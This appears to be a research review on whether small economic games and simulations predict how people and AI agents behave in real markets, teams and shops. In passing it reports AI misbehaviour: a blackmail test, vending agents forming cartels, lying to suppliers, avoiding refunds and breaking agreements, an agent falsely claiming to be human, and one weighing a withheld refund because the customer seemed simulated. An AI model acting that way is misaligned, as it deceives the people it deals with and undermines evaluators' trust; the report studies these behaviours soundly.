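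List studied how scrutiny affects sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were in an experiment. There, price and quality were hardly related unless the buyer could have the card's quality checked and might come back. The people and the goods were the same, but dealers who had seemed generous in the laboratory mostly behaved at the show as if only their reputation mattered.

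Levitt and List illustrate the effect of context with a project that ran the same few games in 15 small communities around the world. In one, the Orma gave generously in the public goods game because they recognised it as a *harambee*, the collection they hold when the community decides to build a school or a road. The researchers had controlled the rules and the payoffs but not what the game reminded people of. The same problem arises when a language model recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma from a textbook.

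Artificial limits matter because people often use the options that an experiment leaves out. When one experiment let people pay to avoid playing the dictator game, most of those who would have shared turned out not to want to share. List's experiment with an option to take money is another example. Time limits can also mislead. In a real job, workers who received extra pay as a gift worked harder than others for the first few hours, but no harder after that. A one-hour experiment would have found only the initial increase in effort.

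### Whether generous players help strangers

Levitt and List knew of no evidence that people with strong social preferences in the laboratory show them elsewhere, though they didn't doubt that someone could find it. In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) looked for such evidence with 363 participants in London. Each person came in on three days of the same week. On the second day they played two dictator games, two ultimatum games, two trust games and a public goods game. In an ultimatum game, the second player can reject the proposed split, which leaves both with nothing. In a trust game, the experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return.

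On the third day, the participants left with £30 in notes and coins and met a research assistant outside. The assistant asked each of them to do one of five things: help carry two boxes to the basement, lend a phone, or give money to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared eight kinds of decision from the games with behaviour in each of the five situations, and with the three requests for money taken together, which gave 48 correlations. Only one was statistically significant. People who sent more money as the first player in a trust game gave more to the children's charity, with a correlation of 0.54. If the games were unrelated to behaviour outside them, about two of the 48 correlations would still be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance. The researchers also used several decisions together to predict each behaviour.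 In 11 of these 18 models, the games accounted for less than a tenth of the variation.

Two-thirds of the correlations between pairs of game decisions were significant. People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in the next, so the participants had not played at random.

Still, the study is weaker evidence against a link than the count of 1 in 48 suggests. Only 274 people had usable field data, with between 44 and 73 in each situation, and some decisions were made by only half of the participants. A correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant with 50 people, and about 0.4 with 25, so the study would usually have missed a modest link.

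Each person also performed only one act outside the laboratory. Whether someone lends a phone depends partly on their mood and how much of a hurry they are in. In the box situation, 88% of people helped, so there were only about six refusals to explain. This kind of noise lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the act)

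A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences between people. Low reliability makes the observed correlation between two measures weaker than the true one. If the true correlation between the game and a single act were 0.5, and their reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.2 (all invented figures), the observed correlation would be about 0.16. Researchers who study AI agents can largely avoid this problem by running each agent hundreds of times in both settings and comparing averages. But they have far fewer models than Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez had people, and extra runs can't make up for that.

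Earlier studies are more mixed. Of the 27 that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list, eight found a link between a game and behaviour outside it, five found none and 14 had mixed results. In Brazil, shrimp fishers' contributions in a public goods game were related to the size of the holes in their traps, a real decision about restraint in using a shared stock. But a close resemblance between the game and the real situation doesn't guarantee a link, since similar games did not predict support for a village project fund in Sierra Leone. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also suspect that journals publish positive results more readily.

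All of these correlations measure whether the people who rank highest in a game also rank highest elsewhere. They don't test whether a change that increases giving in a game, such as letting others watch, also increases it outside. The games could still identify what makes most people more generous, even if they are poor at predicting who is most generous elsewhere.

### Whether real settings are a better guide

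In *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) summarise the economist Colin Camerer's reply to Levitt and List. Camerer argued that the special features of laboratories change behaviour less than Levitt and List suggest, and that there is no evidence that results fail to carry over when researchers design an experiment to mirror a particular setting. He also argued that an experiment on general principles doesn't need to predict behaviour in any particular place. Kessler and Vesterlund reject this, because a general principle ought to hold wherever the relevant conditions do. Camerer's last point also doesn't help someone who wants to know how an AI purchasing agent will behave next month. His point about mirroring is more useful, since a researcher can often copy the agent's actual prompt, tools and time limits.

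Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, object to the idea that field data are better because they are more realistic. They write an outcome as

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

where X₁ is the cause under study and the rest are everything else that affects the outcome. Changing X₁ has the same effect everywhere only if the function splits into two separate parts:

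Y = φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, X_N)

Even then, a one-unit increase has the same effect from every starting point only if φ is a straight line. The card show is one more set of values for X₂ to X_N, so someone predicting a third setting has no general reason to trust the show more than the laboratory.

Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, answer that effects usually change gradually with conditions, so a result is most informative about similar conditions. A setting that differs slightly from a real market is usually another real market, and the same is true of laboratory games. They also complain that their critics, including Falk and Heckman, neglect the limits on choices and time, which they consider among the most important differences between the two kinds of setting.

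This is a good reason to test agents in something close to their real work, but it depends on behaviour changing gradually as the setting changes, which is doubtful for language models. The persona experiments showed that reformatting one paragraph of a prompt can end most of the cooperation between two agents. So a realistic test may not predict behaviour even in a setting that looks almost identical.

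### Weighting each case by how common it is

Levitt and List's six concerns are all reasons a result might fail to carry over. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) call such reasons "threats" and remark that researchers like to cite them because doing so looks prudent. Pearl and Bareinboim instead set out to give a "licensing assumption" that would justify carrying a result over if it were true.

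In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment separately for each age group. They want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers only need to reweight the results by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in the new setting if someone sets the treatment to x. On the right, P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of that outcome in the original experiment among cases of type z, here people of a given age. P\*(z) is the share of such cases in the new setting, and Σ_z means adding up over all types.

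Suppose a company wants to know whether letting its AI agents exchange messages will increase cooperation. Suppose also that the effect depends on whether the two agents in a pair run on the same model.

| Pair | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Effect | Share of pairs in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical models | 50% | 80% | +30 points | 20% |
| Different models | 40% | 45% | +5 points | 80% |
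| All pairs in use | 42% | 52% | +10 points | 100% |

The expected effect in use is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points. A researcher who tested only identical models would have predicted 30 points.

More games between identical models would make the figure of 30 more precise, but they can't fix this because they don't measure e, the effect between different models. The expected effect is 6 + 0.8e, which is 30 if e is also 30 but −2 if e is −10. The self-play data are equally consistent with both. A researcher who can run only a few dozen games should therefore include some mixed pairs, even though this makes the estimate for identical pairs less precise.

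The partner also matters in practice. For example, the format of GPT-5.2's persona affected its cooperation far more when it played against a copy of itself than when it played against scripted opponents.

The formula works only if z covers every difference between the test and real use that changes the effect. If the agents in real use also keep longer records, and long records make messages less effective, the researcher has to measure the effect at each combination of partner and record length. Seven characteristics with two values each would produce 128 combinations. The researcher can ignore any difference that doesn't change the effect, however unrealistic it makes the test look.

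It also matters whether z causes the variation or only correlates with its cause. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skills, which correlate with age but don't affect how people respond to the treatment. People with the same level of skill may be much older or younger in New York than in Los Angeles, so the effect at that level can differ between the cities.

The same could happen if the company sorted pairs by whether one developer made both models. Suppose all the same-developer pairs in the test ran on identical models, but only half of the same-developer pairs in use do. The effect for these pairs would be 30 points in the test and 17.5 in use, although nothing about the agents had changed.

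Simple reweighting also fails if the treatment changes z. For example, agents that can exchange messages might seek out partners that run on the same model. If this raised the share of identical pairs from 20% to 50%, cooperation with messages would be 62.5% instead of 52%, and the effect would be 20.5 points instead of 10. The company would need to know how common each kind of pair is *after* it introduces messages.

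The shares can come from ordinary records, because counting how often different models meet doesn't require an experiment. But a company has no such records before it releases an agent, so it has to guess.

### What a small study can support

Few studies of AI agents measure enough to use the formula, but many useful conclusions require less information. The table lists five kinds of conclusion, roughly in order of how much they assume about the setting a researcher wants to predict.

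| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | The conditions that produced it can also arise there |
| A change has a positive or negative effect | No difference between the settings reverses the effect |
| One model ranks above another | No difference between the settings makes the two models swap places |
| An effect has a certain size | The effect is the same for each type of case, and the researcher knows how common each type is |
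| A behaviour has a certain rate in use | The rate itself is the same for each type of case, and the mix of cases is known and stays as it was |

One clear observation can establish that a behaviour is possible. Anthropic's blackmail test, for instance, showed that Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone in a situation that might one day arise. Not observing a behaviour is much weaker evidence that it is absent. If an agent never lies in 30 negotiations, its true rate of lying in that test could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

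Kessler and Vesterlund point out that the direction of an effect carries over to another setting under weaker conditions than those Falk and Heckman give for its size. Increasing the cause must always move the outcome in the same direction, and no other difference between the settings may reverse this effect. Kessler and Vesterlund think most laboratory studies aim only to find the direction, and that even Levitt and List largely accept such results.

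A review by Gregory Mitchell, reported by the Association for Psychological Science (2012), covered 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results in psychology. The two kinds of result agreed well overall, but in 30 comparisons (14%) the field result was the opposite of the laboratory one. Most of these reversals came from social psychology, the branch closest to the study of AI social reasoning.

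Kessler and Vesterlund describe two reversals in economics that are easy to explain afterwards. The first involves charity auctions in which all bidders, including the losers, pay what they bid. These auctions raised more money than other methods in theory and in the laboratory, but less in the field. Many real donors stayed away, which the laboratory participants could not do.

The other involves Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. They raised less money than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory, but more in the field. The price fell by around 1% or 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5% a day in the field. A later experiment reproduced both results in the laboratory by changing only how fast the price fell.

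Kessler and Vesterlund use these cases to defend laboratory experiments, because the fault was a missing option or a wrong speed rather than the laboratory itself. That is fair, but restricted environments leave out options and change the timing by design, so the same faults are a concern when using them to predict how AI agents will behave.

A ranking of models is less likely to carry over than the direction of a single effect because it contains many comparisons. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and the whole ranking holds only if every pair keeps its order. A ranking also requires a test in which the models behave differently. The bare Prisoner's Dilemma in GT-HarmBench couldn't rank Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast because both always defected.

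A restricted setting can still rank people correctly when the rates measured in it don't carry over. Levitt and List describe a study of donations to university charities in which giving in the laboratory was somewhat correlated with giving in real life. Yet people who had never given to these charities before gave them 60% of their money in the laboratory. The laboratory results would have identified the more generous people better than chance, but they would have been a very poor forecast of how much people donate.

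Predicting the size of an effect in another setting requires the formula or something equivalent. In one field study that Kessler and Vesterlund mention, contributions rose nearly sixfold when a charity announced that it already had 67% of its target rather than 10%. Few people would expect the same increase in every campaign. Levitt and List are slightly more hopeful. They think a laboratory estimate is better than no number, provided the researcher has a model of how the laboratory distorts it.

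How often a behaviour occurs in real-world use is harder to predict than the effect of changing one factor. Suppose the function in Falk and Heckman's equation splits into φ(X₁) + g(X₂, …, X_N). Comparing two values of X₁ in the same setting cancels g, so the effect of changing X₁ is the same in every setting. The rate still includes g, which changes with the setting. An experiment could therefore correctly find that messages raise cooperation by 10 percentage points without revealing whether the rate in use would rise from 20% to 30% or from 80% to 90%.

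Rates can also change because other people respond to them. Levitt and List give the example of bookmakers, who set odds to exploit bettors' known biases. If an agent gives in whenever a buyer claims to be desperate, buyers will learn to claim it. Such claims could then become far more common, even if the agent still responded to them as the researcher had measured.

### Whether easy conditions give a lower bound

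Some researchers try to avoid these problems by making the test easy. In the simulated company built by Yadav and colleagues, for example, agents lose nothing by helping. These researchers argue that agents that fail under favourable conditions will fail at least as often in real use, and that the test therefore gives a lower bound on the failure rate.

Levitt and List make a similar argument about people. If laboratory volunteers are unusually keen to cooperate, their behaviour in games gives an upper bound on how cooperative everyone else is. Not all the evidence they cite supports this. Chief executives in Costa Rica were more trusting and trustworthy than students in the same game. In another experiment, students who played during a class gave more than students who had volunteered.

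The lower bound is guaranteed only if everything that real use adds makes failure more likely, or at least no less likely. Once one addition helps, the outcome depends on which influences are stronger, and the easy test didn't measure them. Suppose agents ignore 40% of requests when helping is free, and that a cost raises this to 60%. If in real use a person follows up on every ignored request, and three-quarters of the follow-ups succeed, only 15% of requests go unanswered in the end. The supposed lower bound of 40% would be far too high, even though the researcher was right about the effect of the cost. (These figures are again invented.)

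Real settings often add reasons to help. Levitt and List name several that laboratories usually leave out, including repeated dealings, personal relationships, free communication and closer scrutiny than any experimenter provides. The card dealers offered high quality at the show when buyers could check it and might buy from them again. Businesses may also design their rules to encourage cooperation if cooperation is profitable.

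AI agents can respond to such incentives too. They responded to the sharing bonus in Yadav and colleagues' own simulation and to the contracts in *CoopEval*. A company that deployed such agents could introduce either incentive.

The argument works better for failures of ability, because incentives can't give an agent a skill it lacks. An agent that can't divide five jobs among three workers in a quiet test is unlikely to manage it with more workers and constant interruptions. But in real use the agent may have a calculator, a planning program or a colleague to ask, and might then succeed.

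A researcher can narrow the claim by stating the conditions it covers, such as "at least 40% of requests will go unanswered where helping has a downside, nobody follows up and nothing else changes". Testing this requires two more versions of the experiment, one where helping has a downside and one where it has a downside and someone also follows up. If fewer requests go unanswered in the second version than in the original easy test, that test did not give a lower bound on failures in workplaces where people follow up.

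## Tests of prediction in larger tasks and real trades

The most direct way to test whether a small game predicts behaviour elsewhere is to run the same models in both the game and a larger setting. Few researchers have done this, and they have mostly used another simulation as the larger setting.

### From economic games to research teams

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models in six economic games, then had the same models work in teams to analyse data and write a scientific report. If the way models play the games predicts how good their reports are, developers could use the games to screen models quickly. Playing all six games once takes about 1.5 minutes, while producing a single report takes about ten.

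Ten copies of a model play each game in two groups of five. In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each player gets 10, but if one player chooses 0, the other nine each lose 10. In other games, players take from a shared pool, give to their group, or contribute to prevent a loss that would affect everyone.

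For the reports, one team prepares the data, a second builds a statistical model, a third evaluates it and a fourth writes up the results. Each team has two or three agents, and all the text the teams read and write counts against one shared budget. The researchers generated the datasets artificially, so they know what a correct report should contain. GPT-5.4-mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

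The table shows how much each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a game behaviour increases by one standard deviation (a typical difference between models). The estimates control for three ability benchmarks, model size, and whether the model reasons before answering.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
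| More contributed to prevent a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| More withdrawn for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| More taken from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| More taken when others can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| More given to one's own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

All but one of the 18 estimates, the +0.043, are statistically distinguishable from zero. But their signs don't support a simple rule that cooperative models make better teams. Models that gave more to their own group wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate reports, but the loss in completeness was larger than the gain in accuracy.

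The largest coefficients in the table are the hardest to trust. The two shared-pool games are nearly identical, so most models probably take similar amounts in both. When two predictors are closely correlated, a regression can give them large coefficients of opposite sign that mean little separately. Here the coefficients are 0.651 and −0.520, so a model one standard deviation above average in both games would have a predicted quality score 0.131 higher.

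The team-production result has a different problem. Players withdraw units from a pool and use them to do their share of a job. If all ten players withdraw 5 units, the job fails and each loses 5. If all withdraw 6, the job succeeds and each gains 14, and if all withdraw 10, it succeeds but each gains only 10. Withdrawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful after that. Kumar and colleagues found that models that withdrew more wrote worse reports, and they say the others conserved resources. They also conclude that models that invest in team production write better reports. Both statements can be true only if most models withdrew too much, and a straight-line estimate doesn't show whether they did.

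The study covers 17,388 runs but only 41 models, and a model's game behaviour is the same in all of its runs. The equation has no term for differences between models that the games and benchmarks leave unexplained, so it treats repeated runs of one model almost as if they were runs of different models. This probably makes the estimates look more certain than they are. Kumar and colleagues also fitted the equation to all 41 models and reported no test on other models. They describe the result as a predictive association, but testing prediction would require fitting the equation to, say, 30 of the models and forecasting the other 11.

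The science task may also have lacked the shortage meant to make cooperation matter. A typical model read about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per run and wrote about 30,000, which cost about 15 cents at the rates the researchers charged. The smallest budget was 50 cents, and only two models averaged more than that. Raising the budget to as much as $10 had no detectable effect on any score. The budget seldom forced one team to go without so that another could finish, much like the stock that couldn't run out in Downes and colleagues' experiment.

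In some runs, the researchers told agents to think about what the others knew and intended. This provides the study's cleanest test of whether an effect carries over from the games to the science teams, because it avoids the problem of comparing different models. The instruction moved play in the games closer to the best outcome for the group, but the effect mostly did not carry over to the science teams, where the instruction had no detectable effect on accuracy or quality and raised completeness by only 0.023.

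### Failures that need work to divide

Other researchers have built richer simulations, which show failures that a small game would leave out. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for invented restaurants and contractors. Agents can search, propose orders, pay, send messages and check for new ones. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and results got much worse as the market grew.

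All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better offer. A bargaining game with one buyer and one seller can't show this bias, because the buyer has no second proposal to wait for. A shopping agent that bargains well in such a game could still overpay in a market because it stops looking too soon.

Dividing a job among agents creates further problems. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. In one assignment, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

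No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average to $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs, and the researchers used the single agent's decision as the standard for the team.

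In the team, a manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second assignment, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who used the recommender gaps to choose a model for the sepsis team would have picked the one with the largest sepsis gap.

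Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on patient data, so they noticed fewer missed cases. When they noticed missed cases, they were less likely to try to fix the program. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

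That calculation isn't proof, because the researchers didn't control which teams ran tests. The model that recorded these behaviours from the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it recorded. Assigning the responsibility to someone is a better test. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, the safety score rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. A group chat and mutual review didn't reliably help. On the recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility isn't a general explanation for unsafe teams.

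In Malenfant's game, described earlier, an agent can also check for danger in another agent's task, but the game lists that check as one of two moves. The sepsis coders were not given testing the whole program as an option, so they had to think of it and decide that it was their job. A game that lists the check as an option removes this step, where many of the teams failed.

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* shared one goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that is too small to run every job. The table shows the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible total.

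| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. In teams of four that could exchange messages, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size.

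Direct messages between agents helped a great deal with the computing budget but made results worse in a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments for patients. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of clinic cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Agents could read shared patient notes in either case, which may have reduced their need for messages. Because the same change had opposite effects on the same model in two office-like tasks, a researcher who predicted the result of one from the other would have got even the direction of the effect wrong.

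In a third environment, groups of agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it paid before seeing the message. Groups honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when that agent had seen it and 19% to 36% when it hadn't.

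To check this explanation, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73.1% of them, compared with 45.5% in unchanged reruns. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference (47.4%), although having a lead had helped with the computing budget. In most of the games in earlier sections, the program delivers every message before the next move, so an agent can't act before its messages arrive.

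Once a rich simulation has revealed such a cause, a small game can isolate it. For instance, a researcher could add a delay to the messages in a two-player game. But before the simulation, it would be hard to know that the delay was worth including.

### Real goods and one real market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded things that people owned. Claude interviewed 69 employees in December 2025 about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend, and it posted offers and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack. The employees couldn't intervene once trading began.

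Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

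The comparison between strong and weak models therefore uses trades that nobody carried out, although the goods, owners and price limits were real. The table gives Anthropic's main estimates. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person, Opus instead of Haiku | +2.07 | 0.001 |
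| Chance that an item sells, Opus instead of Haiku | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price when Opus sells | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus buys | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells, aggressive instructions | +5.2 points | 0.43 |
| Price when an aggressive agent buys | +$0.56 | 0.78 |

The average price was $20.05, so the advantage of having Opus was worth about an eighth of a typical sale. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so differences between people can't easily explain this advantage. However, the price estimates depend on which deals the agents completed, and Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus also found better opportunities. Employees barely noticed the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

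The trades in the mixed markets were never carried out, which probably made little difference to the bargaining itself. Anthropic didn't reveal which market was real until the end, so the agents had no obvious reason to bargain differently. But unexecuted trades can't show whether the goods matched their descriptions, whether people would have honoured a bad deal, or how they would have treated an agent that had out-bargained them before.

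Aggressive instructions made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with, and little of the gap remained once Anthropic accounted for this. The result seems to conflict with NegotiationArena's finding, described earlier, that acting desperate gets better deals, but the two studies tested different tactics. Anthropic also didn't assign the instructions at random, and with 69 people it could have missed a moderate effect. One employee asked for an agent that acted like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, which is close to desperation. That agent talked the price of a broken bicycle down from $75 to $65, but one case can't show whether the tactic works in general.

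Project Deal supports one prediction from simulated negotiations, that people with a stronger model get better prices. Anthropic notes that Zhu, Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size in 2025. But nobody used results from a small game to forecast the size of the advantage in this market, so the results agree only on its direction.

### Simulated shops and real ones

Vending machines allow a closer comparison because the company Andon Labs has run them both in simulation and in offices. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent finds suppliers, sets prices and restocks a machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end.

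Early models sometimes lost track of the task. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* quotes Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash begging for something to do after its business had gone wrong. Later models earned more but behaved worse. *Vending-Bench*, a talk by Andon Labs co-founder Petersson (2026), describes competing agents that formed price cartels, lied to suppliers about rival offers and avoided paying refunds, although nothing in their instructions told them to. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 set a profit record of $11,182 in such a competition while breaking 11 price agreements.

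The real shop in the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) failed differently. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in the company's office for about a month and lost money. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. It sold metal cubes below cost and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. For a time it told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a human who would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

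Most of this came from conversations with customers, who were Anthropic employees who enjoyed trying to make the agent misbehave and kept inventing new ways to do so. A simulation with programmed buyers tests whether an agent can set a price, but not whether it can keep to that price when someone argues. The office shop also had no rivals to form a cartel with, so the absence of cartels there doesn't show that the simulation was wrong about them.

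The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The newer models may not account for all of the improvement, because Anthropic had also added better tools, new instructions, and a rule that the agent must research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and customers had grown tired of asking for discounts.

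The agent was still easy to fool. It accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a colleague had become chief executive. It was also ready to sign a contract fixing a future price for onions, until someone told it that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic had added a second agent as a manager to make the shop more disciplined, but the manager approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared its blind spots.

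Andon Labs used such experiences to revise its simulation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the benchmark, lists hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds among the additions in Vending-Bench 2. These additions make the simulation more useful, but they can't count as predictions of those problems. The best models still make only a small fraction of the $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a skilled person could earn in the simulation.

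By 2026, Petersson and his colleagues considered real vending machines too easy and had moved on to a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Three Claude models ran the shop in turn from March to June. It took in $17,194 and spent $15,744 on computing for the models, before paying for rent, stock and wages. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had made a profit and finished first in the simulated vending business. A shop with rent and staff is much harder to run than a vending machine, so this isn't a fair test of the simulation, but it does show that success in the simulation didn't guarantee success in the shop.

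The café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs under Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent ordered too much, and when a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, it explained how to use the discount. Results improved somewhat after GPT-5.5 took over. But Gemini had run the café during the unusual weeks after it opened, when newspapers were writing about it, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the model. Clean comparisons are rare in real businesses because two agents can't run the same café at the same time.

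Petersson's answer is to copy a real business, with the agent's full history, and continue from that point in simulation. He tried this after a radio station run by a Gemini model played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. Andon Labs repeated the request 25 times for each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, although with 25 trials each, their true rates could still be as high as 11%.

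This method uses one real incident to estimate a rate for a specific situation. It also seems to make agents less likely to notice that they are in a simulation, at least for the first few turns. That matters because Claude Fable 5, in an ordinary simulated shop, had considered withholding a refund because the customer wasn't real. The method can't estimate how often listeners make such requests, and it covers only situations that have already arisen.

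### Pricing algorithms

Economics has an older example of a simulated result followed by field data. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate, but they still learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, its rivals punished it, and prices then gradually returned to the higher level.

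Stephanie Assad and colleagues then studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both had apparently adopted such software. The rise came after a delay, as it would if the programs needed time to learn. Both results could have been predicted from the simulation, which counts in its favour.

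But the match between the simulation and the real stations is incomplete. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how often and how quickly prices moved. They didn't know how the software worked, and the programs in the simulation needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, too many for a station setting real prices. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, and those that did may have changed other things at the same time. Higher margins alone don't show that the software punished price cuts, as the programs in the simulation did.

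The comparison is also weak evidence about the cartels in Vending-Bench, because those agents negotiated their agreements in words and often broke them, while Calvano's programs could react only to prices.

### Forecasts checked after release

In all of these cases, researchers compared the simulation with reality afterwards or not at all. OpenAI has run a stricter test on ordinary chat by making forecasts before a model is released. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI's researchers take past conversations with users, have an unreleased model write a new reply, and count how often the reply shows some kind of misbehaviour, to forecast how often the model will misbehave in use. After release, they make the same measurement on real conversations and compare the two.

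According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the tests covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they saw any data from its use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. Forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

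The size of the rates was harder to predict. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst errors approached a factor of ten. When a rate hardly changed between models, assuming it would stay the same was often the better forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the new method beat that assumption for only 3 of 9 such categories, compared with 8 of 11 where the rate changed more.

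The method works as well as it does largely because past conversations supply the mix of cases that a new model will handle. The reweighting formula in the previous section needs this information, which a small game doesn't provide. Detecting very rare behaviour takes many conversations. OpenAI calculates that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of them. Most of the games in this report ran a few dozen to a few thousand times.

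Replaying old conversations can't show how people would have responded to the new model, because their messages are replies to an older one. This limit would be more serious for bargaining, where the other side's next offer depends on what the agent has just said, so the old transcript would no longer fit after two or three turns. OpenAI has extended the method to agents that use software tools, but a tool is easier to imitate than an opponent with its own interests.

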